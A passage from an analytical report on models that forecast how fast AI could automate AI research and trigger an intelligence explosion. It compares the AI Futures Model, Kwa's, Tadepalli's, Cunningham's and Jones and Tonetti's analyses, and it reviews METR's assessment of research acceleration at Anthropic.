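The 6.1-fold speed-up from a higher research effort shrinks as software improves. With β = 0.5, a tenfold improvement in software makes further improvement 3.2 times harder, which reduces the speed-up to 1.9 unless the laboratory gets better judgement or more computing power.

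### What the revised model predicts

The change of method delayed the forecast considerably. With Lifland's median settings, the old timelines model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 version put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

- Counting experiment compute as an input added about one year.
- Reducing the effect of AI on research before the milestone added about two. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas and had given partly capable AI too large a speed-up, in part because of a bug.
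- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one.
- Changes to other settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons, added the last year.

This is the clearest published test of a tighter bottleneck in these models. Experiment compute accounted for one year of the five-year delay to the milestone, less than the corrections to how AI's help grows and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Experiment compute would matter more after the milestone, when coding is abundant. In the model's sensitivity analysis, pessimistic settings for it could lengthen the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence to more than 6.5 years.

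What happens after full automation depends most on how quickly AI's judgement improves. In the new model's median case, if only judgement improves, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In AI 2027's model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take 32 months at the new model's pace and 15 months at AI 2027's. But in 38% of the new model's simulations, better judgement alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as AI 2027's median.

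Averaging everyone's judgement may also give the wrong result for a mixed group of people and AI. A few excellent researchers can set the direction for a whole laboratory, so their influence may be much greater than their share of the staff. The model also does not allow for human and AI judgement to complement each other.

In 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project reported in its first update of the year that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update added two other ways to estimate the date, by extrapolating coding uplift or company revenue instead of time horizons.

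Kokotajlo's version of the uplift method assumes that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Using the full model's threshold of 32 adds less than four months. The method accounts for unautomated steps only through the choice of threshold, and one reader questioned whether any threshold could work, since an AI might make programmers 20 times as fast and still be useless without them.

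### Corrections by judgement

The forecasters adjust their model's results. In December 2025, Lifland put his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. In the model, data improves in proportion to algorithms, and he guessed that modelling it separately would delay the milestone a little.

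For the period after the Automated Coder, he adjusted the forecast in the other direction, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The model also leaves out the possibility that a laboratory with abundant AI labour might choose research that needs fewer experiments.

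The August update added one of these corrections to the simulation itself. Until then, the forecasting model had left out the time needed to retrain AI with new algorithms. The new version simulates the leading AI model's training run, and the AI Futures Project reports that this makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, made a separate allowance for unforeseen delays. In a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He also capped many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware. Using both a minimum and a maximum fairly reflects that the model's omissions could make its takeoffs too short or too long, but the numbers are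 guesses.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. One parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reduced the calculation to eight parameters. His formula for research effort is

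R = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

In the model, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and to computing power. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI takes over 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The model assumes that the tasks AI does are never the bottleneck. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

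The next table compares research with and without AI, given the same number of people and chips. It uses an α of 0.21, which follows from the midpoints of Kwa's ranges. The last column shows how much AI would increase coding labour in the AI Futures Model if AI had unlimited capacity for the tasks it could do.

| Tasks automated | Human labour per remaining task | Kwa's progress speed-up | Coding labour in the AI Futures Model |
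|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 | 32 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 | 1,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 4.3 | 32,000 times |

Automating 99% of research therefore speeds up software progress by a factor of only 2.6 if computing power stays the same. Across the full ranges of Kwa's parameters, the figure lies between 1.6 and 5. Most of the delay comes from the low returns to labour, not from the 1% of tasks left to people.

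The last column also shows that even a little substitution between tasks has a large effect. Kwa calls the substitution in the AI Futures Model very weak and leaves it out to be cautious. Including it more than triples the effect on coding labour at 90% automation and increases that effect tenfold at 99%. The AI Futures Model then reduces the gain by taking its square root and combining coding with scarce computing power.

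Kwa nevertheless predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Much of this increase comes from computing power, which his assumptions imply will grow roughly 1,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. At the midpoint of his ranges, that growth would raise research output about 120-fold even without automation, so the forecast is not a measure of how much AI speeds up progress.

The remaining human work also shrinks slowly. At the midpoint of Kwa's range for the speed of automation, raising automation from 90% to 99% requires about 900 times as much effective compute, which takes 2.7 years at the 13-fold annual growth he assumes for January 2026. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032. It moves to 2034 if β is 0.9, near the top of his range, and later than 2036 only if ideas quickly become harder to find and automation also proceeds slowly.

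Changing the share of labour in research has little effect on the forecast date, because both labour and computing power grow quickly in the model. If automation came by 2030, each human or AI coder would have much less computing power than today. In slower scenarios, each would have about as much as today.

Lifland objected that Kwa's formula puts no ceiling on the speed of research, so a fixed number of researchers could make progress at any speed with enough chips. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little before 99% automation for this to matter much. The worked example supports him over that range. With 32 times as much coding labour, removing the ceiling from the AI Futures Model would increase the gain in experiment throughput only from a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. With a million times as much, the gain would increase from a factor of 6 to 13. Kwa also presents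 his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of what happens afterwards, because it doesn't treat research judgement as a separate skill.

### Which steps appear in each model

In the next table, "explicit" means a step has its own variable or simulated process. "Folded" means a broader quantity includes the step, so a user can't change that step alone. "Absent" means the step has no effect on the forecast.

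| Step | Davidson (2023) | GATE | AI 2027 | AI Futures Model | Kwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment runtime | Folded into experiment compute | Folded into research spending | Folded into the speed-up | Folded into experiment compute; main training run explicit since August 2026 | Folded into computing power |
| Data work | Folded into research tasks | Absent | Folded into the time people would need | Folded into software progress | Folded into the share of tasks |
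| Evaluation | Folded into research tasks | Folded into research spending | Folded into the speed-up | Folded into research judgement | Folded into the share of tasks |
| Organisational decisions | Folded into research tasks | Absent | Folded into the speed-up | Choice of research folded into judgement; approvals absent | Folded into the share of tasks |
| Hardware procurement | Explicit, through research and spending | Explicit, with adjustment costs | Absent; hardware is fixed | Explicit, as a set forecast | Explicit, as a set forecast |

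The models represent hardware directly more often than any other step, probably because forecasters have figures for chips and spending. Data work, evaluation and organisational decisions never have their own variable. When a model counts one of them as a task, it includes the labour but not the time spent waiting.

Folding also assumes that these steps become automated along with the rest. Suppose laboratories always keep people in charge of 5% of research tasks, such as judging results and approving large runs. In Kwa's model, labour per remaining task could then rise at most 20-fold, and the speed-up from automation would stop at 1.9 instead of reaching 4.3 at 99.9% automation. The gap would be larger if labour mattered more to research than he assumes.

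### How the gaps change the forecasts

Waits matter most when research is fast, so leaving them out makes the fastest scenarios look too likely but barely changes the median of a slow forecast. In the recalculation of AI 2027, the last stage takes two months, less than one three-month training run. If the laboratory had to train a new model from scratch during that stage, the forecast would be too short unless the run took much less time.

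Leaving out AI's effect on hardware probably makes the AI Futures Model's slow scenarios too slow, since new hardware matters more in a long takeoff. The model's range of outcomes may therefore be too wide at both ends, as Halstead's minimum and maximum also imply.

The forecast dates are conditional because the models leave out decisions to stop the work. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast therefore excludes delays like OpenAI's 39-day wait before restarting its largest planned training run. Predicting when a milestone will actually arrive also requires an estimate of how often companies and governments will stop the work, and for how long.

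Better data could narrow some of these gaps, but Chan and colleagues point out that researchers lack evidence on which tasks will stay difficult to automate and how much those tasks will slow progress. Without that evidence, adding a variable for each step would make the models more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. Kwa's model has eight parameters and the AI Futures Model has 33, and both sets are based largely on educated guesses.

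Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, which came from the forecasters behind AI 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was encouraged that his estimates from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same person chose the settings for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. All three methods also use the same simulation of how AI speeds up research, so an error in how it models bottlenecks would affect all three dates.

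## Can automation advance faster than its bottlenecks bind?

The maximum speed-up of research depends on the share of the work that still needs people, and that share keeps falling. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum is 10 times if people still do 10% of the original work, and 100 times if they do 1%. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore multiplies the maximum by ten, as much as going from no automation to 90%. A maximum calculated from today's unautomated share may be far too low for next year.

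Actual speed can rise more slowly than the ceiling, because it also depends on how fast AI does the tasks it has taken over. The next table shows both, calculated with Amdahl's law.

| Work left to people | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

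If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating the last few per cent of tasks hardly speeds up research, because most of the remaining time goes to tasks AI already does. To keep accelerating, a laboratory needs AI that takes over new tasks and also gets faster or cheaper at the ones it already does. Both have to happen quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Two conditions for an explosion

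Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how quickly. The model holds constant the number of human researchers, L, and the number of chips that run AI researchers, Z. Research consists of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so σ is below 1. AI can do some of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. As the level of AI technology, A, rises, AI improves in two ways:

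- Capability. AI can do more of the tasks. The capability elasticity, μ, is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when A rises by 1%.
- Efficiency. Each chip does more research on the tasks AI can already do. The efficiency elasticity, η, is the percentage by which this output rises when A rises by 1%.

In symbols,

human-only share = A^(−μ)

research per chip = c·A^η

where c sets the scale. The human-only share approaches zero but never reaches it. The level of technology grows according to an equation much like the one in most forecasting models:

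growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research output, δ sets the scale, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Research output cannot exceed either of two limits. The tasks left to people impose

R ≤ L · A^(μ/(1−σ))

and the total supply of human and AI labour imposes

R ≤ L + Z·c·A^η

The human limit is the ceiling on research speed set by the tasks left to people, and it rises as more tasks are automated. If σ is 0, so that research needs a fixed amount of every task, this ceiling equals the one from Amdahl's law. The earlier CES formula gave Amdahl's law at σ = 0.5 because its inputs were speeds of work, whereas Tadepalli's model counts the work done on each task and moves researchers to the tasks that still need them. The ceiling rises much faster if tasks can substitute for one another even slightly. With σ =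 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from Epoch AI's GATE model, the ceiling is about 370 times the human-only pace when 10% of tasks are left to people, and more than 130,000 times when 1% are.

Over the long run, R grows in proportion to A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting this into the growth equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λm − β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if λm is greater than β, which requires both

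λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

In an invented example, growth slows if AI takes over 37% of the remaining work with each tenfold rise in A, but explodes if it takes over 50%. Let λ = 1, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and η = 1, so that efficiency improves fast enough. A tenfold rise in A then makes each further percentage gain 3.2 times as hard. If μ is 0.2, the same rise cuts the human-only share by 37% and lifts the ceiling 2.5-fold. Once research is close to the ceiling, its growth rate falls by about a fifth. If μ is 0.3, the human-only share halves, the ceiling rises fourfold, and growth speeds up by about a quarter.

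Neither efficiency nor capability can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, a vast amount of AI labour has to wait for people to finish the tasks they still do. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion even if people always do some of the tasks, whereas Aghion and colleagues' model required machines to take over every task. The acceleration eventually stops if the share of tasks left to people stays fixed, but not if that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

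### What recent AI progress implies

Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizons, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. It also requires an estimate of how much working time goes into tasks of each length. In a sample of 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the long tasks roughly fit a pattern in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

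The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the model holds constant. To allow for ideas becoming harder to find, he compares progress with the growth of research staff at frontier laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives a "return" for each condition, which has to be greater than 1:

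| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An efficiency return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. A capability return of 3.45 means that the same research raises the ceiling set by human tasks about 11-fold. On these figures, automation easily advances fast enough to keep the tasks left to people from becoming the bottleneck, and the likelier obstacle is that AI doesn't become cheap enough to run. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

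The estimated capability return is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The pattern for long tasks comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the estimate from 60% to 30% of the remaining work per doubling, which reduces the capability return to about 1.4. If the 60% is right but σ is 0, the return is about 1.35. With both changes, it is just over 0.5 and the condition fails.

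Task length may also be a poor guide to which tasks stay with people. Choosing a hypothesis or approving a training run can take less than an hour, yet laboratories have automated these steps later than programming tasks that take days. METR's tasks are scored automatically and need little outside context, so they include few such steps. If short but difficult decisions make up much of the work left to people, AI systems with longer time horizons will automate less of it than the formula implies.

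Estimates of efficiency disagree even more. Prices of open models suggest that the computation needed for a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. At the low end, Tadepalli uses Gundlach and colleagues' work to estimate that the gains in training efficiency that don't depend on larger computers came to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years. If AI researchers became more efficient only at that rate, the efficiency return would be about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

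The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, although a shortage of either could stop an explosion. Further automation raises the limit on the speed-up only by shortening steps that AI can take over. In the earlier 100-hour project, 25 hours went to waiting for experiments and 15 to decisions. If AI did everything else instantly, the work would go 2.5 times as fast. Automating nine-tenths of the decisions as well would raise this to 3.8 times. Reaching 25 times would also require cutting the wait by nine-tenths.

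One omission works in the other direction. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is prominent in other forecasts.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues include more of the possible bottlenecks and avoid having to count tasks. They ask how much a gain in AI capability comes back as a further gain through research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

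return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain over 16 points, or about 9% per point. Before rounding, that is about 0.56 of the threshold, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

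In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a far more sceptical estimate, that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. He argues that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to do so. His chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, different views of how much AI has helped research so far could explain most of the gap between 1.8 and 10, as the next table shows.

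| Rise in total research effort over the 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2.1 times | 5% | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.11 | 9.4 |

The 4 in the first row is the engineers' estimate of their own productivity gain, but research effort also includes computing power, which AI doesn't multiply. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Kwa's formula, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises total effort only 2.1-fold. Naam's range would require a 1.3- to 1.6-fold increase. That is lower than the engineers' claims but not unreasonable, given how often people overestimate what AI saves them.

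These figures are averages, but acceleration depends on the most recent gain per point. Suppose research effort rose 1.2-fold over the first eight points and 3.3-fold over the next eight. The total would still be fourfold, but the gain over the last eight points would be 16% per point, about the threshold. Because the gain per point seems to be rising, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam also acknowledges that he may be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

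Cunningham and colleagues note that a strong loop can weaken again if human labour, experiment compute or data runs short. A shortage of inference compute, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, could have the same effect, since a more capable model may be too expensive to run in many copies. They also mention an argument that data will not be a bottleneck, because better algorithms have mainly helped models learn more from each piece of data.

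The result may be a temporary growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. Say each process uses 50 units of compute. Making one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, so the model becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a gain of 9%. A laboratory could therefore meet the condition for acceleration during the first improvement and fail it during the second. Some improvements also have a limit, such as programs that use half of a chip's capacity and so can at most double their speed.

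Money might relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better models. When Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops, their strengths add to that of the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the others need to contribute only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. But economic loops take longer because data centres take time to build, and money cannot remove every obstacle. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

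### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti start from the history of the whole economy. In the March 2026 version of their paper, which they call preliminary, they list essential tasks in several industries and use ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate what share machines performed in each decade. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

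The history supports the idea that the limit set by unautomated tasks rises as machines take on more of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Yet if machines had improved at this rate while doing only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth (the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain) would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks.

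These estimates depend on ChatGPT's judgement of when machines took over each task. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' advantage in private business might have been as small as 0.1 points a year. A lower σ also reduces the effect. At σ = 0.1, instead of the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57% of productivity growth.

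In the model used to look ahead, new ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks in producing both goods and further ideas. Economic output pays for the research. The simulations cover two futures, one in which machines across the economy improve as they have in private business, and one in which they improve as fast as in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
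|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long-run outcome if the human share falls towards zero | growth of 19% a year, reached very slowly | infinite income before 2060 |

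Infinite income is a feature of the mathematics, not a literal forecast. In the slower future, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate.

The difference between the futures comes from a condition much like Tadepalli's. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is greater than 1:

(people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth in total output

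Jones and Tonetti assume that people become 0.5% better at their tasks each year. Initial growth in output is 3%. The ratio is about 1 at an automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at a rate of 4%, and the break-even rate is 1.75%. Even with a ratio of 2, when the feedback loop is strong enough to run away, the explosion takes about 40 years, because weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

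Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In the first case, machines eventually take over all of them; in the second, machines never manage 3% of them; and in the third, machines keep reducing the human share without ever finishing. In the slower future, these cases look the same for 75 years, after which growth explodes in the first and falls back to a low rate in the second. Past data cannot show which case is right.

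Dominic Coey's essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines in a fixed pattern across all tasks, but companies have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottleneck. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can improve itself only by making the whole economy richer. AI might also change how discovery works, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

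Coey also suggests treating AI as a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour. This helps only with tasks that digital workers can do, so it amounts to expecting faster automation. Finally, he proposes letting people and machines do a task together. The model assigns each task to one or the other, so better machines never make people more productive at the tasks that hold growth back. In practice, a researcher may use AI to reach a difficult decision sooner without handing the decision over to it. Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and he doesn't calculate how far any of them would move the dates.

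Another weakness is that the data are old. They end in 2017 for several industries and in 2023 for private business as a whole, before AI agents did much research, so they mostly describe machines that could not learn new kinds of work as AI can. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Neither is a step in AI research, most of which takes place on computers. A laboratory still depends on the slower economy for chips, buildings and electricity.

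### Which assumption separates the answers?

In their September 2026 review of much of this evidence, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. On diminishing returns, they cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates that each doubling of research effort has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency, depending on the field. If AI did all the research, those returns persisted and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

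These estimates also affect the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which assumes a return to research of 1. With a return of 1.9, each capability point would have to add only 8% to research effort, and even the average gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would be enough. But the tenfold acceleration assumes full automation from the start, so it doesn't show whether AI can get past the last human tasks.

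On whether automation can outpace its bottlenecks, Chan and colleagues' review relies on a 2026 study by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. According to the review, the study finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect. It shows that bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough to cause one. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the review, so its agreement with the study is not independent support.

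The answers differ most on whether automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower σ than Tadepalli, but their automation rate affects the result more. Using their σ of 0.3 in Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to 1.9, still well above 1. Using their automation rate for private business instead lowers it to 0.05. The next table shows how much the assumed rates differ. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling on the speed-up rises tenfold each time the human share falls to a tenth of its previous value.

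| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in the human share | Time for it to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 135 years |
| Computer industry | 4% | 57 years |
| Tadepalli, 30% of remaining work per doubling of the horizon | 37% | 5 years |
| Tadepalli, 60% of remaining work per doubling of the horizon | 69% | 2 years |

The last two rows count only the growth in time horizons that comes from software. They measure research tasks, while the first two measure the whole economy, so all four rates could be correct. People who expect an explosion assume that every part of AI research will be automated about as fast as programming has been, while those who expect a slow acceleration assume that the remaining parts resemble tasks that have been hard to automate for decades. Cunningham and colleagues' gain per capability point also depends on how readily the remaining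 parts can be automated, because each new model helps research more if it takes over more of the work that people still do.

The human share could also stop falling. If 3% of research always needed people, the ceiling would be 33 times today's pace under Amdahl's law, 150 times with Jones and Tonetti's σ, and about 8,000 times with Tadepalli's. Substitution matters much more in this case, because a laboratory can no longer raise the ceiling by automating further. Even the lowest ceiling would allow a very large acceleration if the laboratory had enough computing power and could finish its experiments in time.

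## What do measurements inside the laboratories show?

Testing these models requires data that AI companies rarely publish. In 2026 Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, which concluded that the company was probably improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Data from other companies and from public benchmarks show smaller gains, partly because they measure different things.

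### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on many topics, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

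METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could delete any non-public information before publication. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the deletions and to indicate which findings depended on what was deleted. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

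Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them.

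### The benchmark index

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR plotted the AECI scores of released and unreleased models over time, dating each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, so a chart of only released models would have missed the latest progress.

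Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year appears to match its progress "between October 2023 and October 2025". Overall, drawing also on the deleted evidence, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about the answer.

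The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the scale of the index. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that its predecessor failed. The size of the improvement depends on how much harder those tasks are than the others, so an index needs an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

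The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez writes that METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and that almost every version gave a figure near two. An estimate as low as 1.1 therefore seems unusual, but the benchmark scores alone cannot rule it out.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate also drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because it tuned its models less closely to the tests. A company that is catching up can use methods others have already proved, so its pace may be a poor measure of how fast the world's best model improves. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

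The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the rise may include a one-off jump. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a sudden gain. Allowing for this, he estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

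| Analysis of the index | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump with Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump with Mythos | 1.63 |

The whole increase was probably not a jump, because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend after Mythos. They are also why the estimate rose during the autumn. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

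Future scores should help show how much of the increase will last. dprkay puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which means the earlier one was about 15. If Ord is right, the index should rise by about 21 points over the next year, because that is the lasting pace and a jump supplied most of the other eight. If the whole acceleration lasts, the index should rise by 29.

METR lists other reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical ability. For example, Rodriguez mentions that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

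### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has grown, but it was also growing before October 2025 and so already contributed to the earlier trend. Only a change in its growth rate could explain why the trend became steeper. This argument does not fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at its usual average rate and still reach the models in large steps. It also does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, which would speed up research in a different way.

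If compute growth did not change, better algorithms and data must account for the whole increase. Suppose they supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025 and growing compute supplied the other half. Progress in algorithms and data then had to triple for total progress to double.

METR subjectively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time.

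Anthropic's employees offered some support. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some ideas once went untested because each took up to two days to program, and that AI now lets people try many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and METR has had to keep much of its reasoning private. The 80% figure is therefore the judgement of people who have seen better evidence than anyone else outside the company, but readers cannot reproduce it.

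The estimate can be converted into a rough speed-up in progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without the additional help from AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2 if the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it is three times the old one. These figures compare AI's present contribution with its contribution in 2024–25, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all could be somewhat larger.

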